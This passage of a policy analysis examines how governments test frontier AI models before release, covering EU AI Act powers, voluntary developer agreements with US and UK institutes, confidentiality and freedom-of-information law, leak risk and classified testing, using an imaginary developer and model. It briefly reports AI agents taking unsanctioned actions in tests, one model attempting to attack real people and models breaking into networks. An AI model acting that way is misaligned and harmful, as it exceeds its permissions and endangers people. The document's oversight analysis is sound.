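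The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, made a narrower claim in an AFP story carried by The New Indian Express. He said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider suffered a loss of control that affected the EU's internal market.

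Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", which are hard to apply when a model that is not for sale breaks into a real company. The table applies the two readings to Heron.

| Heron's situation | On the Commission's reading | On the sceptics' reading |
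|---|---|---|
| Calder is training or testing it, without incident | Calder already has duties, though Regnier's statement does not clearly cover enforcement | The Act does not apply yet |
| It breaks into a Dutch company's network during a test | The Commission can act | Doubtful: Heron is not on the market |
| Calder sells it, but only to American organisations | Unclear: Calder may never become the provider of Heron in the EU | The Act does not apply |
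| Calder sells it in the EU | The Commission can act | The Commission can act |

The Commission's July rules help it a little. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", so it evidently expects to act before some launches. But it first needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, which is hard to get without access to the model.

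The third case resembles that of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept within the United States. A legal right to test is weakest here, because a developer can avoid it by not selling in Europe. European banks and hospitals would still face attacks by anyone who stole the model or misused it from America.

### Would compulsion end voluntary access?

Under the voluntary system, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In his letter to Parliament, Henry de Zoete credited "trusted relationships" with letting AISI test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A willing developer can tell testers about a new model months ahead and lend them its engineers, while a developer under a legal order may supply only what the order lists.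 The Commission's rules allow regulators to write orders broadly, but regulators still cannot request a model they don't know exists.

A developer could also delay its launch in a country that compels testing. This threat is more serious for Britain than for the EU, which is a much larger market. Some British politicians nevertheless want Andy Burnham's government to regulate American developers more strictly, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

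Supporters of a legal right can point out that developers did not abandon Europe after the new powers took effect on 2 August. By 10 September ENISA, which relies on developers' consent, was testing Mythos 5 and had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is only weak evidence that the powers helped, because the talks over Mythos had begun months earlier, but the powers evidently did not end those talks. Voluntary access also proved unreliable where no law required it. AISI had good relations with Anthropic but still did not get Mythos 5.1.

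A government can keep voluntary testing as the normal route and use its legal power only when a developer refuses. The AI Act partly works this way already, because the AI Office may start with a structured dialogue before it demands access to a model. Developers would have a reason to cooperate early if they believed the regulator would use its power.

That belief is uncertain. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei told Soares that it needs political backing, money and technical experts "to act immediately". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that restricting a model is also difficult because the provider can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one.

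A European right to test also binds the developer but not the American government. If Washington forbade Calder to share Heron with foreigners while the Commission demanded access, Calder would have to disobey one of them or keep Heron out of Europe. The Commission's strongest threat, barring the model from the EU market, would deprive European customers of the model without giving its testers access. An unnamed EU official admitted in the AFP story that the delay over Mythos could happen again.

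## Whether developers would withdraw if governments passed results on

CAISI and AISI have no right to test models, so they depend on developers' goodwill, which they might lose by passing a company's results to another government. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property and may start withholding information if an institute shares that property too widely. This would do the most damage where the institute cannot compel companies and does not know what to ask for. She also expects work on common standards to become harder if relations worsen.

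A developer could also withdraw partially. Calder, the imaginary developer, could keep sending its models to CAISI but send them two weeks before launch instead of two months, or leave out the reduced-safeguard version, and outsiders would not notice. Whether Calder would have grounds for complaint depends on what it signed.

### What the companies signed

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the agreements "non-legally binding". Governments generally use memoranda for non-binding agreements, but a memorandum can contain binding clauses. A company that shares an unreleased model would probably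 also want an enforceable promise of secrecy, perhaps in a separate document.

A government spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST described its arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements", so it is unclear whether those three companies signed memoranda or contracts.

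Even less is known about the British side. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI has traced its pre-release testing to an agreement at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so any promise of secrecy it makes presumably comes from a government department.

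In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, so Parliament cannot tell how many developers have refused access.

NIST announced all five American agreements without publishing their text, and AISI and its partners have not published theirs. It is unclear whether anyone has requested the American agreements under freedom of information law. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents on the White House's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's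 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework is separate from the companies' agreements with CAISI, but the refusal suggests that the administration would resist releasing the agreements too.

### What NIST's standard contract would allow

The nearest public text is NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a template for joint research with companies. It is older than CAISI, and there is no evidence that any AI developer signed it. It is still a reasonable guide, because CAISI is part of NIST and uses this type of contract. CAISI signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computing. Members of NIST's AI consortium also sign one, but NIST gives that version only to qualifying applicants.

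The table applies the 2018 template to Heron, Calder's model, and to a plan by CAISI to send what it learned to AISI.

| Subject | NIST's standard terms | Effect on sending material to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Confidential information that the company provides and "developed exclusively at private expense", unless it is already public or NIST developed it independently | Covers Calder's description of its filters. Does not clearly cover a score that CAISI produced |
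| Who may receive it | No other person, firm "or other entity" without the company's written consent, unless the law requires release | AISI may not see the filter description unless Calder agrees in writing |
| Permitted use | Only the purposes in the research plan | The plan could name joint work with AISI |
| Review | Thirty days for the other side to check a publication or other public disclosure | A private report to AISI is probably not a public disclosure |
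| Return or deletion | NIST returns or destroys the company's material when the agreement ends | CAISI would need the same promise from AISI |
| Duration | The secrecy clauses survive the agreement, with no end date | AISI would presumably have to accept an open-ended duty |
| Exit | Either side may leave on thirty days' notice | Calder could leave before its next model is ready |

The template treats test results differently from the company's own secrets. A score that CAISI produced would be "CRADA Data", recorded information that the joint research produced. Each side may use this data for its own purposes if it meets its other obligations. CAISI could therefore argue that it may tell AISI, without asking Calder, that Heron can break into a small company's network, if the message contains none of Calder's secrets.

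Calder could reply that Heron's existence is a secret and that the finding reveals what an unreleased product can do. It would have the better case before the launch, but a much weaker one afterwards. Transcripts are harder to classify because CAISI makes them by running its tests, but a rival could use thousands of Heron's answers to train a copy of the model.

The real agreements must differ from the template, because it allows only NIST employees on NIST's project team, whereas evaluators from across the American government may take part in CAISI's tests. The companies have evidently accepted a longer list of recipients. The list may also be growing informally, since officials at the renamed centre were recently asked to report to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Adding AISI would take one more line in the contract, though a company might care more about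 that addition than about the other recipients.

The template also lets either side end the agreement immediately if the people who signed it try to settle a dispute and fail. A developer that objected to onward sharing under such a contract could withdraw through this ordinary process.

### Duties that bind officials without a contract

Officials have legal duties of secrecy even if the memoranda are not binding. In the United States the main one comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that applies to federal employees. An official who discloses, without legal authority, trade secrets or similar business information learned on the job can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* in 1979 that a company cannot sue under the Act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose.

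The Act forbids disclosure that is "not authorized by law" and has no special provision for foreign governments. Calder's consent would give an American official a simple defence. Without that consent, the official would need a statute, or a regulation with the force of law, that permits the transfer. The 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes would hardly be enough, because it made sharing subject to national laws and contracts.

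Another statute protects companies that sign cooperative research agreements. It forbids the agency to disclose confidential business information obtained from the company, with no time limit. The agency may also protect information that the research produced, but only for up to five years, and only if it would have counted as a trade secret had the company supplied it. NIST's summary of the programme, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), gives five years for both, which understates the protection for information the company supplied.

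For Heron, CAISI would therefore have to keep Calder's filter description secret but could choose whether to protect its own scores. The statute applies only if the agreement with Calder is a cooperative research agreement. If it is an ordinary memorandum, Calder has to rely on the Trade Secrets Act and whatever the memorandum promises.

English law starts from a judge-made duty of confidence, which needs no contract. Since *Coco v Clark* in 1968, courts have asked whether the information was confidential, whether the recipient got it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it so, and whether the recipient used it without permission to the owner's harm. A developer can seek an injunction or damages, but the court can weigh the public interest in disclosure, which would help an official who had warned hospitals about a dangerous flaw.

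The duty of confidence also binds public bodies. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the tax authority because a senior official had discussed a film investment company's affairs off the record with two journalists. An AISI official who passed Calder's secrets to a friendly government could not assume that this was lawful just because the conversation was private.

Some of these duties do not apply once the information is shared with another government. An AISI employee who leaked Heron's transcripts would not commit an offence under the American Trade Secrets Act, which covers American officials. Calder could still go to an English court, because a person who receives information knowing that it is confidential generally has a duty to keep it so. If the transcripts were then sent to France or Japan, Calder's protection would depend on that country's law. A developer might therefore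 reasonably agree to sharing with one named recipient but not with the whole Network.

### How developers reacted when results travelled

Anthropic did not withdraw after the earliest known transfer of results, which covered AISI's tests of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in 2024 it let both institutes test the upgraded model, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company looked forward to "continuing this work together".

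Anthropic also had something to gain from working with government testers. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, told FedScoop that much of the expertise on threats to national security is inside government. A company that stops giving testers its models loses their help.

OpenAI and Anthropic knew from the start that the American institute would work with the British one. NIST's August 2024 announcement included a plan to give the two companies feedback "in close collaboration with" the British institute.

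In 2025, the companies gave both institutes extensive access for security testing, according to the companies' published accounts, which the British law firm Burges Salmon summarised. AISI had versions of OpenAI's models that answered requests without refusing, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored them for safety. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and could exploit them in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed those two within one business day.

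The UK government has openly stated, in a factsheet on AISI's work, that the institute's findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, after the two institutes had cooperated publicly for years. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's expertise complemented the company's own testing, while Google declined to comment further, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

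This is good evidence that developers tolerate sharing between two institutes they already work with, but weak evidence that they would tolerate sharing with the rest of the Network or without their permission. In the cases with a public record, the developer agreed to the exchange or at least knew the institutes were cooperating. No institute is known to have passed on a result against a developer's wishes, so how a developer would react is unknown.

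The closest substitute for direct evidence is how a developer responded to embarrassing published results. In late July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs of AI agents, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It documented such actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing these findings probably does a company more harm than sending a confidential note to the Canadian government would. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

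Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI a few weeks later, but resentment is an unlikely reason, because the company excluded everyone else outside the United States too.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, provide little evidence on this question. The 2024 cards give few details of the joint tests, which could reflect reluctance to spread the results. But the cards came out before the institutes' reports, and neither company is known to have objected when the institutes published their scores.

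### Why developers have refused access

Some refusals came before governments had any results to share. In the spring of 2024, Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. His objection sounds practical, and the company had solved the problem by June.

When OpenAI signed its memorandum in August 2024, Sam Altman gave a political reason for preferring American testers. He wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" and that the US "needs to continue to lead", according to SC Media. He was probably not objecting to sharing, since OpenAI later let both institutes test o1. The reported reason for withholding models from AISI in 2026 was a White House request.

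The known refusals have had practical or political causes, and none followed a complaint about onward sharing, though private refusals could be different. The institutes may have avoided such complaints by being cautious. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

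The same article reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. Developers already withhold what they regard as most valuable, and they could withhold more without leaving the arrangement. The first sign of this would probably be a shorter testing period or a vaguer description of the filters.

Developers also have more reason to stay with CAISI than with AISI. The US government cut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and few companies would want to quarrel with a government that can do that. A developer that dropped AISI would lose only useful testing and some good publicity. CAISI should therefore be less worried about developers withdrawing if it sends a summary to London than AISI would be if it sent one to Ottawa or Nairobi. Yet CAISI seems to have been no more willing to share results, which suggests that something other than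 developers' reactions was holding it back.

Thurnherr points out that institutes would have less need for good relations with companies if they could force them to share information. Narayan has defended Britain's voluntary system but has not ruled out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek.

### How to find out

The easiest step would be for CAISI and AISI to publish how often they asked developers for permission to share something and how often developers refused. They need not name the companies. If developers almost always agreed, officials could no longer cite the risk of withdrawal as a general reason for not sharing.

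The institutes could also publish template clauses, as NIST already does for ordinary research. A useful clause would name the recipients and let CAISI send them a short summary of its findings unless the developer objected within, say, ten days. It would also allow immediate warnings about flaws in other companies' software and require recipients to delete the developer's material when CAISI does. Developers could sign the clause, amend it or strike it out, and their edits would show whether they object to the recipient, the timing or the amount of detail.

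CAISI and AISI could test how developers respond by asking the five companies to let Canada's institute have a one-page summary of each new model's tests before launch and the full report afterwards. Canada is a sensible choice because it already has an agreement with Britain on channels for sensitive reporting. Each company would decide separately whether to share the summary, the scores and the transcripts. When a company released its next model to CAISI and AISI for testing, they would check whether it gave them as much time as before, a version with safeguards reduced to the same degree, and as good a description of the filters.

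Five companies are too few for firm conclusions, and a change in White House policy during the trial could obscure the effect. Companies might also behave better because they knew officials were watching. Still, if a company refused a summary before launch but accepted it on launch day, officials would learn that it objected to the timing.

Technology might reduce what developers have to agree to. CAISI is working with OpenMined on ways to run a test while keeping the model, the data or the questions confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). If this work succeeds, Canada's institute could use its own questions to test Heron and receive only the scores, without showing Calder the questions. Calder would still have to allow the test.

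None of these steps would show how a developer reacts to sharing that it has not approved. The EU may produce evidence of this without planning to, because the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators without the developer's consent. If the Commission does so, the developer might sue, say less in its next talks with the AI Office, delay its next European launch, or do nothing.

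## Whether shared results can be kept from the public and from leaks

Calder, the imaginary developer, might agree to let CAISI send its report on Heron to three other governments. Each government's copy would be subject to that country's disclosure law, and a US promise of secrecy does not bind a British court. The report could also leak through theft or a careless email.

In 2010 the British Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain in confidence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had warned that the United States might share less as a result. An American judge had already described the treatment in public, which weakened the case for secrecy, and in 2013 Parliament restricted this kind of disclosure in court. Officials face the same problem outside court when a journalist asks for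 a partner government's document.

### What the disclosure laws protect

Under a freedom of information law, officials must release a government document on request unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions are absolute. Under others, officials must still release the document if the public interest in releasing it is strong enough. The table includes Australia as an example of the Network's smaller members. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange information with AISI on what leading models can do, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*.

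| Law | Provision | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | Exemption 1 | Properly classified information | No |
| | Exemption 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | No |
| | Exemption 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person" | No |
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Section 23 | Information from or about the security and intelligence agencies | No |
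| | Section 24 | Other information that must stay secret for national security | Yes |
| | Section 27 | Information whose release would harm foreign relations, and confidential information from another state | Yes |
| | Section 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be an unlawful breach of confidence | Only indirectly: a court weighs the public interest in deciding whether the breach is unlawful |
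| | Section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Article 4(1)(a) | Public security, defence and international relations | No |
| | Article 4(2) | Commercial interests, inspections and investigations | Yes |
| Australian Freedom of Information Act 1982 | Section 33 | Security and foreign relations, and anything a foreign government passed on in confidence | No |
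| | Section 45 | Information whose release would let its supplier sue for breach of confidence | No |
| | Section 47G | Other business information | Yes |

In the United States, officials can use Exemption 1 only for classified documents and Exemption 3 only if a suitable statute exists. Otherwise, the best protection for a company's information is Exemption 4, which the Supreme Court widened in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked how much food-stamp money individual shops received. For 45 years, courts had let agencies withhold such data mainly when releasing it would impair the government's ability to get information or cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and held that "confidential" means private or secret.

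The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains the new test to agencies. The owner must customarily keep the information private, and the government may also have to give some assurance of secrecy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, because the shops had received one. The department advises agencies to consider both conditions and accepts that an assurance can be implied. It also cites an earlier ruling that a statement can be confidential even if the speaker knows a limited group will see it. Calder therefore would probably not lose Exemption 4 protection just by letting AISI read its secrets.

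### One report, four requests

In this example, the Heron report is unclassified, CAISI sent it to the others in confidence, and Heron is now on sale. The report contains Calder's description of its filters, CAISI's scores, and some private hacking questions that AISI lent for the test. A journalist asks for the report in Washington, London, Brussels and Canberra.

In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects the filter description. The scores are harder to withhold because CAISI produced them itself, and the exemption covers only information obtained "from a person". Calder could argue that the scores reveal facts about its product that it had supplied in confidence. If its agreement with CAISI is a cooperative research agreement, CAISI could withhold the scores under Exemption 3, using the five-year statutory protection for research results. Otherwise CAISI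 might have to release them unless it had classified them. Since 2016 an agency has also generally had to foresee harm from releasing a record before it can withhold it, and releasing scores for a superseded model may not cause any.

AISI's questions are the least protected part. They are hardly commercial information, so Exemption 4 is a poor fit. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover requests for assistance that the American government had sent to foreign governments. Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2 to withhold material that might help people evade the law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011. CAISI could classify the questions, since American rules allow classifying information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, but then fewer people could use them.

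In London, the Cabinet Office would handle the request on AISI's behalf. It could protect the filter description under sections 41 and 43. The scores came from another state in confidence, so section 27 covers them, but officials must weigh the public interest. If the scores showed that the government knew about a serious danger and kept quiet, the case for release would be strong. The journalist could appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. A minister can veto an order to release, but the Supreme Court narrowed that power in 2015. AISI wrote the hacking questions itself, so it would have to rely on section 24 or a similar exemption, and would probably succeed.

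The European Commission would normally consult CAISI and Calder but would make its own decision. Calder's filter description is commercial information, which the AI Act's confidentiality duties also protect. The Commission could withhold the scores and the questions by citing harm to relations with the United States, and it would not have to weigh the public interest in releasing them. EU courts usually give it wide discretion in judging such harm.

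A test report is safest from public release in Australia, where section 33 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts everything a foreign government passed on in confidence. A journalist's request for the scores is more likely to succeed in the United States, which may surprise a developer who worries mainly about foreign recipients.

The British and Australian protections depend on CAISI having sent the report in confidence. The UK government published only a summary of its 2024 memorandum with the United States, so outsiders cannot check whether the full text includes a secrecy clause. CAISI could mark each report as confidential to remove any doubt that it was sent in confidence.

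### What requesters have received

No request for a full pre-release test report from CAISI or AISI appears to be on record. Requesters have asked the American institute for other documents. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers asked for the minutes and agendas of its consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with it, and NIST sent documents in an interim response (Feathers, 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024) is a request for the reports that companies had to file on large models under President Biden's executive order. NIST replied, but it is unclear whether it released any. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a Christian legal group, asked in 2025 for the institute's messages containing words such as "misinformation". The outcome of that request is also unclear.

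Protect Democracy requested the White House's unpublished testing framework in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August. This was the closest request to one for a test report. In the lawsuit that followed, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small outlet, but The Information also reported the refusal.

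The government used every exemption that might protect a test report. It withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. It withheld 28 other records, mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release, under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4. It justified Exemption 4 by saying that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The public therefore cannot learn from these records whether AISI was a trusted partner.

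The office relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. Protect Democracy (2026) had told the court that the legal protections behind the government's clearinghouse for software flaws were due to expire on 30 September. If the 2015 Act lapses, it still protects information shared before then, so an expiry would probably not have helped the requester. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

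British requests show a similar pattern. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that a consultancy learned the technology department had run no trials under the government's memorandum with OpenAI in the agreement's first seven months. But the Home Office refused a request for the evaluation of AI tools it had tried out on asylum applications, and the Information Commissioner agreed that sections 35 (policy-making) and 41 covered it, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

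British officials have also used the national security exemption for requests only loosely related to AI, or unrelated to it. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) describes a case about the 2024 general election in which the technology department, which then housed AISI, cited section 24 but released some information while the Commissioner was investigating. A request for AISI's full report would probably reveal that a test took place, perhaps with a summary, and little else.

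### Personal data in the test records

Some test records contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A score on 40 hacking challenges does not, but testers who study whether a model helps novices with laboratory work hold the participants' names, education and results. A developer that explains how customers misuse its model may include their conversations. Agents that can reach the internet may also collect information about strangers, and the transcripts of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people may identify those people.

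European and British law restrict sending personal data abroad, even to another government. France's institute follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, while the AI Office follows a similar regulation for EU bodies. A transfer is easiest if the EU has formally decided that the destination protects data well enough. Its decision on Britain covers public bodies, so the AI Office could send a transcript to AISI. Its decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme. Britain's own decision on the United States has the same limit, so neither covers a transfer to CAISI.

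Two public bodies can transfer personal data between countries under a binding agreement that protects the people whose data is shared, or under a non-binding arrangement that a data protection regulator approves. British law has similar routes. Since a 2025 Act, its general test has been whether protection abroad would be materially lower than in the UK. An exception for important reasons of public interest could cover an urgent warning but is a poor basis for routine exchanges. A European authority using its official powers cannot rely on a participant's consent to the transfer.

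Institutes can avoid most of these rules by removing personal details. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people it describes. The French institute could therefore send CAISI trial results labelled by number and keep the list that matches numbers to names. Personal details are harder to remove from transcripts because a name can appear anywhere in thousands of pages.

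People can also ask an institute for the data it holds about them. The victim of an attack by an AI agent could ask AISI for the passages about them, subject to exemptions such as national security. A British victim would find it harder to get a copy held by CAISI, because the US Privacy Act mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents.

### How leaks add up

Thurnherr argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that each new recipient of a report raises the chance of a leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for one recipient, about 4% for two, and about 18% for ten.

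The 2% is an assumption, not an estimate, and real leaks are unlikely to be independent. If all ten governments read the report on one shared system, and a break-in there is the only way it can leak, the chance of a leak stays at 2%. If two recipients never leak the same report, the chance is 20%. Recipients' security also differs, and a foreign spy agency would target the weakest.

The risk of a leak may depend more on how many people read a report than on how many governments receive it. If each reader has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 2% with ten readers and about 18% with a hundred. Sharing the report with ten governments that each let ten people read it would then be about as risky as circulating it to a hundred officials in one government.

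The calculation also leaves out how much harm a leak would do. If leaking a short summary would do a tenth as much harm as leaking the full report, sending the summary to ten governments carries slightly less expected harm than sending the full report to one. A leak also does less harm after the model has launched.

Allied governments have leaked classified information. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold allied secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. Jack Teixeira, an American airman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, some of them about allies. It is unclear whether anyone has leaked an AI institute's confidential results.

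### Whether secrecy hides weak tests

Secrecy that protects good tests also keeps outsiders from finding the flaws in bad ones. For example, outsiders could spot the conflicting scores for OpenAI's o1 only because NIST had published both accounts.

The Standing, a small news tracker, reported in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that CAISI stopped publishing its assessments because officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to in June. The Standing also reported that CAISI had published more than 40 assessments, which may be too high because NIST gave that figure for completed evaluations. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the June executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government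 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The case for accountability goes beyond bad tests, because officials could also abuse their power to decide who gets a model. Allen (2026) made this case for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, citing the administration's past retaliation against AI companies. TechRadar reported that the White House has defended keeping parts of the process secret. Even Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy, which is that a published hacking benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect.

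That reason applies much more to the benchmark's questions than to the number of models tested or the time spent on each. AISI has published a good deal without releasing its private questions. The UK government issued the institute's first report on the abilities of leading models. Jade Leung, AISI's technology chief, called it the most robust public evidence from a government body so far. She was describing her own employer's work, but outsiders can check the report against other evidence.

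Sharing between governments could help, because AISI's specialists can spot a weak American test even if the public never sees it. It could also make both governments publish less. Once AISI includes CAISI's confidential findings in a report, British officials have a new reason to refuse requests for the report, and CAISI can object if AISI wants to publish it. Because both institutes rely on the same developers, both may also be reluctant to embarrass them. AISI could limit the problem by keeping foreign material in a separate annex, so that it can still release its own work.

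### Requests worth making

A ruling on the Protect Democracy records would show whether American courts accept the government's broad use of these exemptions, but it would not settle the status of scores that CAISI produced itself. A journalist could test this by asking CAISI for its unpublished task-by-task scores on o1, which is now two years old. The journalist could also ask AISI for the biology findings on o1 that it withheld in 2024, and appeal if AISI refused. If the Commissioner upheld the refusal for such an old model, American officials would have less reason to fear British disclosure law. If the Commissioner ordered the release, they would learn what to send only as a summary.

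To estimate the risk of leaks, each institute could count how many partner reports it receives, how many people read them, and how many copies or logins go missing. Partners could exchange these figures privately, and after a few years they would have a better estimate than the assumed 2%.

The Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office could check the quality of secret tests. Each could read a sample of confidential reports and publish a judgement on whether the testers had followed the Network's guidance, without naming a model or disclosing a test question. If the auditors found that the secret tests were much worse than the published ones, partner governments would have good reason to ask for transcripts as well as the main findings.

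## Whether classified test results can cross borders

If CAISI classified its report on Heron, a journalist who asked for it in Washington would almost certainly not get it, but CAISI would also find it much harder to send the report to London. Calder's consent would no longer be enough, because the transfer would have to comply with secrecy agreements, most of which governments wrote decades before anyone tested AI models.

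### What makes a test secret

Sometimes the questions are secret. A hard question written for Heron by a warhead designer shows what is hard about the designer's job, and a foreign weapons programme could learn from that without seeing the answer. In other tests the questions are harmless, but the marking can reveal sensitive information. If an expert notes that Heron's reply is right except for one step, anyone who reads the note nearly has the right reply.

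A finding can be secret even if the test questions and answers are never released. If officials announced that the AI model Heron could solve a particular weapons problem, anyone with a login would know what to ask it.

Tests can also expose weaknesses in the tester's own systems. In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, during an exercise with US intelligence agencies (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The official cautioned that this does not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and named the head of the NSA as his source. The NSA declined to comment, so an ally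 following the news had two different accounts and no test report. The full report would be very useful to an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it secret.

### Who runs the secret tests

CAISI is a civilian standards office, and other agencies hold most of the classified knowledge it needs. To get it, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, as the United States hosted the Network's first meeting. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They work on nuclear, chemical, biological and hacking risks, lend each other experts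 and equipment, and attack models together to test them.

Agencies in the taskforce follow one country's classification rules, so they can share far more with each other than the Network's members can. But CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, doesn't control its members' classified information. The Energy Department decides what happens to nuclear findings, and the NSA has similar control over hacking findings. Trump's June order gave agencies until 1 August to set up the classified hacking benchmark, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). If AISI wanted to know how close Heron came to the order's threshold, CAISI would probably have to ask the NSA.

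The best-documented secret tests are those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads for the Energy Department. It began adversarial tests of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use the model to help develop weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not publish the findings.

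This work depends on politics as well as on secure facilities. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The break was not complete, since intelligence agencies were testing Mythos within months, but it is unclear whether the nuclear-related tests of Anthropic's models continued.

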